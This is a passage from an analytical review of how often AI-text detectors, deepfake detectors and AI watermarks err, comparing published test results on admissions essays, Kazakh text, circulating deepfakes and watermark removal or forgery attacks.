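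Later results are mixed. Schnell describes work by Jiang and colleagues, who trained their own detectors on essays from the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Their detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and showed no disadvantage for non-native speakers. Because these detectors were built for one exam, their results are weak evidence about general tools. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* cites two tests from 2026. Stowe and colleagues found that detectors penalize non-native writers of English, while Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in a Czech replication.

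### An audit with 1,992 human passages

Jabarian and Imas used 1,992 human passages, a larger and more varied set than in any of the early papers with small test sets. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart of similar length and content for every passage. Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram, GPTZero, OriginalityAI and an older open classifier based on the RoBERTa language model. The table gives the results for the two detectors that reappear in later tests, at the thresholds that Jabarian and Imas tuned on the same passages. It shows misses as a range across the four AI models.

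| Kind of text | Average words | Human passages | Upper bound if none flagged | Pangram FPR | GPTZero FPR | Pangram misses | GPTZero misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | 967 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0% | 0.45% | 0% | 0–3.2% |
| Résumés | 790 | 192 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 460 | 300 | 0.99% | 0.08% | 1.0% | 0–0.3% | 0–1.7% |
| Blogs | 199 | 200 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.5% | 0–1% | 0–4.5% |
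| Restaurant reviews | 133 | 100 | 3.0% | 0.75% | 1.0% | 0–2% | 2–7% |
| Amazon reviews | 80 | 200 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0–0.5% | 0.5–5% |

Both detectors did worse on short texts. Jabarian and Imas also tested about 160 passages of under 50 words, where Pangram's FPR reached 2.5% for restaurant reviews. Pangram also missed 22% of the news items by one AI model. The miss rates for news are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that the 22% represents two misses in only nine passages.

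Jabarian and Imas also tried fixed thresholds. At 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, which gives an upper bound of 0.15% on its false positive rate, and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI texts. GPTZero flagged 0.71% of the human passages at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, because none of them scored in between. OriginalityAI flagged only 0.11% at 0.5 but missed 37% of the texts by one model. The RoBERTa classifier flagged 95% of the human passages.

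Jabarian and Imas go further than their sample allows when they compare detectors at a maximum false positive rate of 0.01%. In a test with 1,992 human passages, one false positive is a rate of 0.05%, so a detector can meet the 0.01% limit only by making none. Any limit below 0.05% would have given the same result.

Half of the audit's passages come from novels published before 2000, and none are student essays. All six sources are public datasets, so the detectors' developers could have trained them on some of the passages. The audit is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags published English prose of more than about 200 words, but a university would need a test on the kind of text it plans to check.

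### Admissions essays from before ChatGPT

*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) draws on 7,462 applications to an American master's program in public policy from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. Applicants in the first three cycles wrote almost entirely before ChatGPT existed, so their essays can serve as known human writing. The standard errors in the published tables imply about 3,900 such applicants, and therefore about 19,500 essays. The essays were also private, so the developers of the detectors are unlikely to have seen them.

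GPTZero and Pangram both label texts as "AI", "human" or "mixed" (containing both kinds of writing). GPTZero also gives a level of confidence. The false positive rate depends heavily on which labels count as positive. The table gives its range over the three cycles, for single essays and for applicants with at least one flagged essay.

| Labels that count as a positive | GPTZero, essays | GPTZero, applicants | Pangram, essays | Pangram, applicants |
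|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" (for GPTZero, only with high confidence) | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% |
| "AI" with any confidence | 0.3–0.4% | 1.3–1.8% | – | – |
| "AI" or "mixed" with high confidence | 0.6–1.0% | 2.9–4.3% | – | – |
| "AI" or "mixed" with any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% |

GPTZero's false positive rate for essays is about ten times as high under the broadest reading as under the strictest, and Pangram's increases even more. A teacher who treats "mixed" as proof of some AI use therefore relies on a much less accurate test than the one that produced the detector's best figures.

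Comparing the per-essay and per-applicant rates also shows whether errors cluster on a few people whose style tends to trigger false flags. GPTZero, for example, had an FPR of 1.4% per essay. If its errors were independent, it would have flagged 6.8% of applicants, and it flagged 6.4%. In this group, at least, false flags were spread across many honest writers.

The 2022 applications are less certain to be free of AI text. The deadline came one day after ChatGPT's release, and Isley and colleagues assume that AI use was negligible. But Pangram flagged 11.9% of applicants that year as "AI" or "mixed", compared with 6.3% and 7.2% in the two years before, an increase too large to be chance. Some applicants may have used earlier AI writing tools, in which case a few of these flags were correct and the true FPR was lower. There is much less doubt about the 2020 and 2021 figures.

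These essays also help answer the question that Liang and colleagues raised. Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher FPR for international applicants or for those who took TOEFL or IELTS, another English exam. This rules out a rate near 61% for such writers with current detectors. It can't rule out a modest difference, because only 1,580 applicants in all six cycles submitted language scores. If half of them applied before ChatGPT, an FPR of 0.8% would mean about six false flags in that group, too few to reliably detect even a doubling of the risk. Applicants to a selective program can also spend weeks revising their essays, unlike the people who wrote the TOEFL essays during an exam.

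The strict label is accurate enough to measure AI use in the whole pool. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in 2025. If the other 44% wrote everything themselves and the applicant-level false positive rate was still 0.8%, GPTZero flagged only about four of the more than 1,100 applicants by mistake.

### Rules about AI use and the false positive rate

So far the negatives have been texts that people wrote without AI. But many writers now use a chatbot for part of the work, and whether flagging such a text is an error depends on the rule the reader is enforcing. A student who uses AI to correct an essay's grammar breaks a rule against all AI use, but not one that permits help with language.

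Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, measured how much the definition of AI-generated text matters. They had 99 people write texts in an editor with a built-in AI assistant and recorded every edit, prompt and reply. This produced 362 usable texts, 95 of them written without the assistant. Because the recordings show where each word came from, they could apply different definitions to the same texts. They counted every label other than "human", including "mixed", as a positive.

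| What counts as AI-generated | GPTZero FPR | Pangram FPR |
|---|---|---|
| A document with at least half of its words from AI | 11.5% | 15.5% |
| A sentence with at least half of its words from AI | 18.1% | 33.5% |
| An AI sentence that answers the prompt directly or contains a key idea | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| An AI sentence, unless the writer only asked for polishing | 54.3% | 60.1% |

None of these rates means that the detectors wrongly flag 11% or 60% of human writing. In the first row, the negatives include texts in which AI wrote up to half of the words. The published rates fit 148 negatives, 95 purely human and 53 partly AI-written. GPTZero would then have flagged 17 of the negatives and Pangram 23, and all of those could be among the 53 texts that contain AI writing.

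In the last row, the negatives include sentences that an AI system had polished. A detector that judges wording will tend to flag these, and it can't see the prompt that would show they count as negatives. GPTZero's sentence-level rates are also somewhat too high, because it gives no verdict on some short sentences and Dycke and colleagues counted each of these as an error. They used another AI model to label which sentences broke the last two rules, and its labels agreed well with those of two human judges on a sample of 70.

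An institution can't rely on an FPR from a test that used a stricter rule on AI use than its own. If a university allows AI for polishing but relies on an FPR for texts written entirely without AI, it will accuse students who followed its policy, even if that FPR is accurate.

### Kazakh passages and web pages

Most evidence about AI-text detectors comes from English. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* reports a test on Kazakh, which none of the main commercial detectors list as supported. The benchmark contains 3,811 human passages from encyclopedias, news sites, other web pages and student work, all from before ChatGPT. Five free, downloadable detectors trained on English classified 1,530 of these passages at their default thresholds.

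The five detectors had FPRs of 81.4%, 59.3%, 25.5%, 11.8% and zero. TMR, which had the highest rate, gave human passages higher scores than AI passages on average, so it did worse than guessing. The detector with an FPR of zero also caught none of the AI passages. Having no false positives on 1,530 human passages supports an upper bound of 0.2% on its FPR, but a program that never flags anything would get the same result. New thresholds didn't help the other detectors. When thresholds were set to give an FPR of about 1% on a separate set of Kazakh passages, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI texts.

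A native speaker checked 52 of the human passages and accepted only 33 as valid. Most of the others had broken or missing text, and some read like machine translation. These flaws can't explain the high false-positive rates, however, since TMR flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages and another detector, Fakespot, flagged 9.

A detector built for Kazakh did much better. It combines two methods and uses thresholds set on Kazakh text of similar length. It flagged 0.9% of the human test passages and caught 85% of AI texts from models it had been trained on. The interval for that false positive rate is wide, from 0.4% to 2.7%, mostly because only 391 passages were available for setting the threshold. The 0.9% is also probably slightly too low, because the test results influenced which version was chosen as final. The rate on the development passages was 1.5%.

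Error rates also vary between kinds of English text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) ran detectors on 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026 and used the pages from before 2022 to estimate false positives. An open version of Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites but more on commercial ones. Outside English, Binoculars caught only 15% of the AI texts in a benchmark. The paper therefore estimates separate false positive rates for each language, type of site and text length, rather than one per detector, and uses them to correct the share of flagged pages.

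Even after this correction, the estimate of AI text in 2019 ranges from 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on how well connected a site is. ChatGPT was still three years away, so some of this is probably human text that the correction failed to remove, though automatically generated pages did exist. An error of a few points is still small next to the estimate that 24% of pages contained AI text in August 2026.

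### Human text after editing

Researchers who test whether a detector can withstand tampering usually alter only the AI texts. Shill and Nandi point out that human writing also goes through grammar checkers, converters and formatting tools before it reaches a detector. They made the same changes to human and AI texts. They set the thresholds of nine open detectors to give a false positive rate of 1% on unaltered human text, then counted how many of the altered human texts were flagged as AI.

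The worst changes altered how the text is stored but not how it looks to a reader. After one of them, a detector that measures only word predictability flagged 98% of human documents in one benchmark and all 1,440 in another. Better detectors did not always make fewer of these errors. Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 2% of the altered human texts when it used a small language model and almost 100% when it used the larger models its developers recommend.

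These are worst cases, since few honest writers submit essays full of hidden characters, and a simple cleaning step before detection brought the 98% rate back to 1%. Machine translation into another language and back is a more realistic change, because it resembles what some people do when they write in a second language. The classifier RADAR flagged 37% of human documents after this translation, which no cleaning program can undo. Whether those flags are errors again depends on the rule for counting errors, since a machine chose the final wording.

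Isley and colleagues had a mild version of this problem. Their software for converting the applications into plain text had left formatting marks, headers and essay questions in the files. When they removed this material, 865 of roughly 37,600 essays were no longer labeled "AI". Some of those essays may have come from AI, but the applicants' words had not changed. A university that feeds PDF files into a detector could get a different FPR from the one in a published test for this reason alone.

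Shortening a text can have a similar effect. At the threshold that flagged 1% of full human documents, RADAR flagged 61% of 50-word human texts. Fast-DetectGPT stayed at 1% but caught far fewer AI texts, and Binoculars hardly changed. In the Kazakh test, one classifier trained on the benchmark itself flagged 7.6% of full passages and 24.4% of 50-word excerpts, partly because the AI texts in its training data were shorter than the human ones and it had learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI. TMR flagged far fewer of the short excerpts than of the full passages. There is no general correction for length, so a detector's errors need to be counted at each length where someone plans to use it.

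### Low rates that held up

| Earlier result | Later or larger test | FPR in that test |
|---|---|---|
| Desaire and colleagues: no errors on 60 scientific articles | 5,000 introductions to scientific papers, with a retrained model | about 1% |
| Developers of Binoculars: 0.01% | 990,000 texts in a public collection | 0.4–0.7% |
| Jabarian and Imas: GPTZero, 0.71% of 1,992 passages | about 19,500 admissions essays, "AI" with high confidence | 0.1–0.3% |
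| Jabarian and Imas: Pangram, none of 1,992 passages | the same essays, "AI" | 0.0–0.1% |

The low FPRs for GPTZero and Pangram have held up best. Two independent groups found FPRs below 1% on different texts, and the essays in the larger test were private. For unedited English prose of a few hundred words, counting only the "AI" label, reasonable estimates of the FPR are now about 0.1% for Pangram and a few tenths of a percent for GPTZero.

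The false positive rate in the admissions essays was higher than the vendors' stronger figure of 1 in 10,000. In each of the three early cycles, Pangram labeled at least one essay as "AI" for 0.2% to 0.5% of applicants, or about a dozen people in total. That means at least a dozen false positives in 19,500 essays, or about 6 in 10,000. At the vendors' rate there should have been two, and the chance of a dozen or more would be around one in a million. Without the doubtful 2022 cycle, about eight applicants remain, where one or two would be expected. The vendors' figure may still be right for other kinds of text.

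For most other uses, the tests either found much higher error rates or included too few texts to estimate them. Commercial detectors have had little independent testing on passages under 50 words, and the free detectors tested on Kazakh were useless for that language. The "mixed" label matters most in schools, because it covers the students most likely to dispute a flag. An instructor who treated that label as evidence against the applicants of 2020 to 2022 would have suspected about 1 in 17 of them using GPTZero and about 1 in 13 using Pangram, nearly all of whom had written their essays before ChatGPT existed.

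## Deepfake detectors on benchmarks and on circulating media

Deepfake benchmarks usually have enough files, but the files come from a small number of people, original recordings and forgery programs. Many benchmarks contain tens of thousands of videos or hundreds of thousands of pictures, and by the rule of three, that many results without an error would support a very low error rate. In use, however, a detector has to classify media involving people and programs that the benchmark did not include.

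### Thousands of clips from a few programs

Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) released about 1.5 million manipulated face images in *FaceForensics++*. The images soon became a standard for training and testing detectors. Three programs made all of them, and because they are frames from videos, many are nearly identical to the frames next to them.

The number of independent trials in such a benchmark depends on the question. There are a great many for testing whether a detector works on other frames from the same videos, but only three for testing whether it works on another forgery program. A detector that succeeds on all three programs could still fail on up to 63% of programs, according to the exact bound from the section on small tests. Even this bound assumes that the three are a random sample of all programs and that the detector was not trained on them. In practice, developers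 often train and test on the same programs.

The Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest that Facebook and other companies ran in 2019 and 2020, used a larger collection. *Understanding Audiovisual Deepfake Detection* (2024) reports that it has 119,154 ten-second videos but only 486 different people, or about 245 videos per person. The effective sample is about 4,700 videos if a detector's results on videos of the same person have a correlation of 0.1, and 486 if they are perfectly correlated. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (2019) describes an early version of the collection with about 5,000 videos and two face-altering algorithms.

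The contest also showed how much a score can depend on the choice of test videos. *Detecting Deepfake Videos Using Euler Video Magnification* (2021) reports that 2,265 teams took part and that the best system was 82.56% accurate. That was the top score on the public test, where teams could see their results and adjust their systems. The organizers also tested the entries on videos the teams never saw, which *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) presents as the way to get an accurate picture of the field. The best entry was about 65% accurate on those videos, according to Facebook's announcement of the results, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Both tests had thousands of videos, so chance cannot explain a gap of 17 percentage points.

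### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known in-the-wild test, meaning one that uses content that circulated publicly. Most of the team worked at TrueMedia.org, a nonprofit whose website let journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public submit suspicious media. They collected items that people had flagged there or on social media in 2024. The items came from 88 websites and were in 52 languages.

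For each kind of media, Chandra and colleagues ran three open-source detectors without further training. They also tested 22 commercial models from seven companies, none of which had been trained on the data. The table gives the average AUC of the open detectors and the results of the commercial model they list as best. The last row follows from their published figures for precision, the share of flagged items that were fake.

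| | Video | Audio | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 45 hours | 56.5 hours | 1,975 images |
| Real and fake items | 1,072 and 964 | 1,110 and 710 | 767 and 1,208 |
| Open detectors, AUC on earlier benchmarks | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Open detectors, AUC on this test | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Best commercial model, accuracy | 78% | 89% | 82% |
| Best commercial model, fakes caught | 77% | 84% | 71% |
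| Best commercial model, real items flagged | about 21% | about 7% | about 1% |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. The scores in their table match the audio and image figures but show a fall of only 41% for video. These percentages can sound milder than they are because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector that falls from 1.00 to 0.51 is barely better than guessing.

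The commercial models did much better, but their accuracy figures don't show how often they missed fakes and how often they wrongly flagged real media. The image model in the table wrongly flagged about 1% of real pictures and missed 29% of the fakes. Another image model had a higher accuracy, 86%, because it caught more fakes, but it also flagged about 4% of the real pictures. The best video model flagged a fifth of the real videos, which is too many for its results to support an accusation.

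People tended to submit items when they could not tell whether they were real, so these error rates come from real and fake items that were probably harder than average. A platform that scans every upload would probably see fewer errors per item, although the test cannot show how many fewer.

The audio results also have a labeling problem. When no original source settled whether a recording was real, Chandra and colleagues labeled it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. They acknowledge that this ties the labels to existing detectors. The rule favors the commercial models, which had their best results on audio.

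Chandra and colleagues conclude that no commercial model reached the accuracy of trained analysts, which they put at 90% or more, but they did not test analysts against known answers. The head of the labeling team checked a random tenth of the labels and disagreed with 6.6% of those for videos, 7.9% for audio and 9% for images. The researchers inferred from this that analysts should be able to reach 90%. Agreement does not establish accuracy, because two people can give the same wrong answer. However, most of the disagreements were over whether to call an item "unknown", and the team left such items out of the test. The analysts could also search for the original recording and read fact-checkers' articles, while a detector had only the file. The 90% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what a careful investigation can achieve, but not of how well people can spot fakes by looking at them.

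### Better training on the same images

Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest. The best video detector reached 75% accuracy and the best audio detector 86%, but the image detectors reached only 61% to 69%. One retrained image detector labelled every image "fake", which was correct for about 61% of them. Chandra and colleagues suggested that reliable detection may need new kinds of model as well as better training data.

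In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) showed that ordinary models could do much better. They took three standard image-recognition networks, added a single layer that outputs "real" or "fake", and trained them on 1,161 of the images. They tried many learning rates and schedules and used a small part of the training images to choose among them. On the 789 test images, two of the networks were 81% accurate and the third 79%. The 95% interval for 81% runs from about 78% to 84%, so the test cannot show whether the commercial model, at 82%, is more accurate than these networks.

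Castaneda and colleagues present this as the result of better tuning of a baseline that had scored 63%, but they also changed which layers were trained. The original baseline keeps a pretrained network fixed and trains only the last layer. They retrained the whole network because they found that this worked better.

The result from Castaneda and colleagues removes most of the support for the idea that circulating images require a new kind of model. It is consistent with another suggestion by Chandra and colleagues, that commercial tools perform better mainly because of their training data. The finding that published detectors failed on circulating media still stands, because Castaneda and colleagues trained on images from the same collection, year and users as the test images. For the same reason, their 81% is weak evidence of how well the model would detect fakes from programs released later.

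They also report that one network could catch more than 30% of the fakes without any false positives. The test set had only about 300 real images, so finding no false positives gives an upper bound of about 1% on the false positive rate. A 1% rate may be low enough for choosing which images to review first, but not for removing images automatically.

### Shortcut learning

A detector's scores could fall from near-perfect to guessing for two reasons. It may have learned traces of forgery that newer programs no longer leave. Or it may have learned a difference between the real and fake items in its training data that has nothing to do with forgery, which researchers call shortcut learning. For example, if a benchmark's real photos are compressed and its fakes are not, a detector can get a high score by measuring compression. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026)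 cites an analysis that found such compression and resolution shortcuts in GenImage, a benchmark with millions of pictures.

Chandra and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation. Two of their video detectors were about 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, which few older benchmarks include. Retraining on examples of such videos shrank the gap to about 5%. But detectors that look for altered faces still did much worse on videos with an altered object or background.

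*Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) shows how hard it can be to keep shortcuts out of a test, even one with over 500,000 fake images. Pirogov and Artemev work for Sumsub, which sells identity checks and so has a commercial interest in how well free detectors perform. They published their code and data, so others can check the results. Despite the paper's title, the fakes had not circulated. Pirogov and Artemev made them by running two face-swapping programs, SimSwap and Inswapper, on three public collections of face photographs.

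They tested six open-source detectors from 2019 to 2023. Three had an AUC above 0.6 on the SimSwap images, and two did on the Inswapper images. The detector released with FaceForensics++ scored 0.52 on SimSwap and 0.57 on Inswapper, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The best detector, SBI, scored 0.96 on SimSwap but 0.76 on Inswapper.

Half a million images make the random error in these scores tiny, but the test has only six combinations of program and photo collection, and scores can differ greatly between them. On SimSwap images, a detector called MAT had an AUC of 0.99 for one collection of everyday photos and 0.49 for a collection of celebrity portraits. A tester who had used only one of these collections could have found MAT nearly perfect or no better than chance, with a very narrow confidence interval in both cases.

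In another part of the test, Pirogov and Artemev compressed the fakes but not the real photos. MAT's AUC on the celebrity portraits rose from 0.49 to 0.72, even though compression should make forgery harder to detect. Pirogov and Artemev explain that some detectors treated compression as a sign that an image was fake. A higher score here may therefore mean only that a detector is detecting compression.

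### A simple classifier as a check on benchmarks

Pagon, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?*, tested how well a program without any special design for forgery could do on recent benchmarks. They used large neural networks that had learned general features of videos, images or speech from unlabeled data. Without training these networks further, they averaged the numbers that each layer produced for a file. They then trained a linear classifier on these averages. Such a classifier can only multiply each average by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold.

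| Benchmark | Linear classifier | Best specialized detector | Other detectors it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video: AIGVDBench, 31 generators | AUC 0.885 | AUC 0.898 | 8 of 9 |
| Images: Celeb-DF++, 22 face-altering methods | AUC 0.797 | AUC 0.830 | 7 of 7 |
| Audio: ASVspoof 2019 | EER 4.8% | EER 4.0% | 4 of 4 |

The equal error rate (EER), used for audio, is the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally common, so lower is better. The video classifier was trained on real videos and fakes from a single generator.

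Pagon and colleagues also ran the audio classifier on fake speech from 84 newer generators, and it caught 89% on average. This test contained no real recordings, so the FPR can't be calculated, and a program that always answered "fake" would have caught 100%.

If a simple classifier on general-purpose features nearly matches the best specialized detector on a benchmark, a high score there is weak evidence that the specialized detector has any forensic ability. It may be using the same broad differences between the real and fake files as the simple classifier. Pagon and colleagues do not claim that this is necessarily so, but they argue that the detector's developers should have to show that it works where the simple classifier fails.

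Like the simple classifier, one of the open detectors that Chandra and colleagues tested is a single trained layer on top of a frozen general-purpose network. Its AUC on circulating images was only 0.56. This is evidence against the objection that general-purpose features may contain real traces of forgery, which would make the simple classifier a good detector and the benchmark sound. The comparison is indirect, though, because the open detector used a different network and older training data.

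The audit has statistical weaknesses of its own. Pagon and colleagues trained two types of classifier on every layer and reported the best result, apparently chosen using the test data. The choice of layer mattered a great deal for images, where one type had an AUC of 0.80 at layer 6 and 0.48 at layer 11. The classifier's true performance is therefore probably somewhat lower than the table shows, particularly for images. The image test also had only 178 real items, which gives an AUC near 0.80 a margin of about 0.04 either way.

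Scores also varied widely between generators. The video classifier had an AUC of 1.00 on the generator it had trained on and 0.63 on the hardest one, and the audio classifier caught between 39% and 100% of the fakes, depending on the generator. Pagon and colleagues found that a new generator tended to be easy to detect when its output was closer to the fakes in the training data than to the real items. For video, the rank correlation between this relative closeness and the AUC reached 0.94 at the best layer. Adding a generator that resembles the old ones therefore increases the number of files without testing much that is new. Even if a detector caught all of 31 completely independent generators, the upper bound on the share of generators it misses would be 9%.

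### Thirty-six tools and 21 real images

Independent tests on difficult images can avoid some of these problems, but many are small. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) compares five commercial services, seven general-purpose AI models that can read images, and 24 open-source detectors on 100 hand-picked images, 79 of them fake and 21 real. The fakes include face swaps, stills from AI videos and real photos edited with AI on a phone.

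The table gives the results for five of the tools as counts. Deshmukh and colleagues do not calculate confidence intervals, so the last column gives exact binomial intervals calculated from their counts.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | FPR compatible with the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 3% to 36% |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 1% to 30% |
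| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | up to 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | up to 13% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71 of 79 | 21 of 21 | at least 87% |

Six of the 36 tools flagged none of the 21 real images, so the published results give them a perfect score of 1.000 on real images. One of the six, DeCLIP, flagged none of the fakes either. For the other five, 21 images are too few to distinguish an excellent false positive rate of 0.1% from a terrible one of 10%.

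The data from Deshmukh and colleagues don't support their claim that a user could plausibly trust Neural Defend and Reality Defender without human review because they rarely flag genuine photographs. Neural Defend flagged one in seven, and even the low end of its interval, 3%, would mean 30,000 false alarms in a million genuine photographs.

The test does support some other conclusions. GLM-5.2 labeled every real image fake, which is enough to rule it out as a detector, at least with the prompt used here. Its accuracy was still 71% because most of the images were fake. Neural Defend missed one fake and Reality Defender missed 13, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance on these images. The difference is less certain to hold for other images, because the 79 fakes come from only 21 sources and are not a random sample. Deshmukh and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and describe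 the collection as a stress test, not a measure of accuracy in the field.

### Circulating media and detectors from 2026

The near-chance scores on Deepfake-Eval-2024 came from open detectors that had not been trained on recent fakes. Newer detectors do much better on the same test. Miyachi and Uys work for BitMind, which sells a detector and keeps retraining it on fakes from a public competition that rewards participants for making fakes that current detectors miss. They tested the detector's April 2026 version on 19 public datasets with one fixed setup.

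The detector's AUC was 0.915 on the circulating images (95% interval 0.893 to 0.932) and 0.822 on 814 circulating videos (0.791 to 0.848). The best commercial models of 2024 had scored 0.90 on images and 0.79 on videos. The detector scored 0.936 on Sumsub's unaltered images, where SBI, the best of the older detectors, averaged 0.857.

These scores are still far below the detector's AUC of 0.9999 on GenImage, and the difference is larger at a low FPR. With the threshold set for an FPR of 1%, the detector caught 99.9% of the fakes on GenImage, 58% of the circulating images and 24% of the circulating videos. In a batch of 1,000 videos with 50 fakes, it would catch about 12 of the fakes and wrongly flag about 10 real videos. The 24% figure is uncertain because the test had only 429 real videos, so about four of them determine where the 1% threshold falls.

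BitMind tested its own product, though it reported the unflattering figures prominently and released the test software. Miyachi and Uys also checked several datasets for near-copies of the detector's training data. They do not list a check of Deepfake-Eval-2024, whose items had been on the public web for over a year before the tested version of the detector came out. If some of those items got into the training data, the detector's scores on that test are too high.

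To avoid this problem, they also ran the April detector on fakes that the competition's participants made in June and July 2026. At its standard threshold, it caught 92% of about 16,000 images and 80% of about 17,000 videos. These collections contain no real media, so they can't be used to measure the false positive rate. The same threshold wrongly flagged 14% of the real circulating videos.

Retraining raised the detector's AUC from 0.842 for the November 2025 version to 0.902 for the April 2026 version, on a fixed set of images that included fakes from recent generators. The later version had trained on other images from those generators, so the gain shows the value of recent examples, not an ability to recognize fakes from unfamiliar generators. The November version had not trained on images from those generators, so its score is the better guide to how a detector will perform on the next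 generator.

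## Tests against attackers

Most deepfake benchmarks use fakes made by people who were not trying to fool the detector under test. Someone who wants to spread a fake, or to discredit a real photograph by getting it flagged, can look for whatever change the detector handles worst. Most of the tests below concern watermarks, which are often far less robust in these tests than in the papers that introduced them.

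### Surviving a list of edits

Watermark developers usually test robustness with a fixed list of edits. Wen and colleagues tested Tree-Ring, the watermark that hides rings in an image generator's starting noise, against six edits, including rotation, compression, cropping and blurring. At an FPR of 1%, their detector caught all the unaltered marked images and an average of 69% of the edited ones. The AUC for the edited images was 0.975, which again looks much better than the TPR at a low FPR.

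An average detection rate is a poor measure of how well a detector withstands an attacker, who will use whichever edit works best. The detector could average 69% by catching 69% of the images after each of the six edits, or by catching 83% after five of them and none after the sixth. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for image watermarks, notes that earlier tests concentrated on simple distortions of this kind. Testing a longer list of edits helps somewhat. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) retests Tree-Ring with StirMark, an older benchmark with a wide range of distortions. But developers can tune a watermark to any published list, and attackers can use edits that are not on it.

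In *Steganalysis on Digital Watermarking* (2024), Tree-Ring's detector withstood every distortion tested but failed against an attack that extracted a pattern from marked images. The attack required no knowledge of the watermark's design. The winning team at a removal contest held with the 2024 NeurIPS conference on machine learning found an even simpler method. According to *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025), one edit removes Tree-Ring marks with little visible change and requires no training or additional AI model.

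### What an attack test has to state

An adaptive test uses an attack designed for the detector being tested. To interpret the result, a reader has to know the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and has access to, how much effort the attack takes, and how much damage to the content is acceptable, because changing any of these can turn a failed attack into a successful one.

A watermark can resist forgery but not removal, so the result of a test depends on the attacker's goal. Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev (2024) attacked Google's text watermark in *Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark*. Forgery succeeded 4% of the time and removal more than 90%. Tripling the number of queries to the watermarked model raised the success rate for forgery to 15%.

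In *A Crack in the Bark*, Lin and Juarez (2025) attacked Tree-Ring and were much more successful when they had access to part of the generator. After an attack that used only public pictures and the pixels of marked images, the detector still caught 48% of the marked images. It caught 4% after their best attack, which also used the generator's autoencoder, the component that translates between pixels and the compressed form in which the generator works.

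*Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how an attack's success depends on how much damage to the picture is allowed. The attack changes a picture in small steps, each of which adds some damage. On one image generator, the detector found the Gaussian Shading watermark in 94% of pictures after 20 steps, 18% after 50 and none after 100.

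Before AI watermarks became common, machine learning researchers had learned that an attack's success can depend on how much the attacker knows about the detector. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and Hany Farid attacked a detector of AI-generated images that had an AUC of 0.95. When they had full knowledge of the detector, changes too small to see brought its AUC below 0.001. When they had no access to it, they still reduced the AUC to 0.22, which means the detector usually rated the altered fakes as more likely to be real than real pictures.

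The same year, Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues examined thirteen published defenses against adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier go wrong. They broke all thirteen, although the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. Designers have little incentive to keep improving a failed attack on their own system, so their adaptive tests are weaker evidence than a serious attempt by someone else.

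*Character Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* argues that a suitable attack can bypass any fixed defense. Its experiments on text watermarks cannot establish a claim that broad, and the impossibility theorem described earlier supports a similar conclusion only under specific assumptions about the attacker.

### Claims and later breaks

The table compares original results with later attacks and includes two studies not yet mentioned. In *UnMarker*, Kassis and Hengartner (2024) present a removal attack meant to work on any image watermark. In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) paraphrased watermarked texts.

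| Watermark and original result | Attack | Attacker's access | Sample | Outcome | Loss of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring: 69% detected after six edits | Removal, Lin and Juarez | The generator's autoencoder | Reference sets of 1,500 and 7,000 images | Detection fell from 97% to 4% | Comparable to the baseline |
| Tree-Ring: as above | Removal, Müller and colleagues | One marked image and an unrelated generator | 100 images for each of four generators | 0–41% still detected | PSNR 21–23 |
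| Tree-Ring: as above | Forgery, Müller and colleagues | Same | 100 photographs for each of four generators | 20–100% flagged | PSNR 21 |
| Gaussian Shading: robust to common edits | Removal, Müller and colleagues | Same | 100 images for each of four generators | None still detected | PSNR 21–23 |
| Gaussian Shading: as above | Forgery, Müller and colleagues | Same | 100 photographs for each of four generators | 86–100% flagged | PSNR 21 |
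| SynthID for images: robust to everyday edits | Removal, Kassis and Hengartner | No detector and no knowledge of the watermark | – | Removed more than half the time | – |
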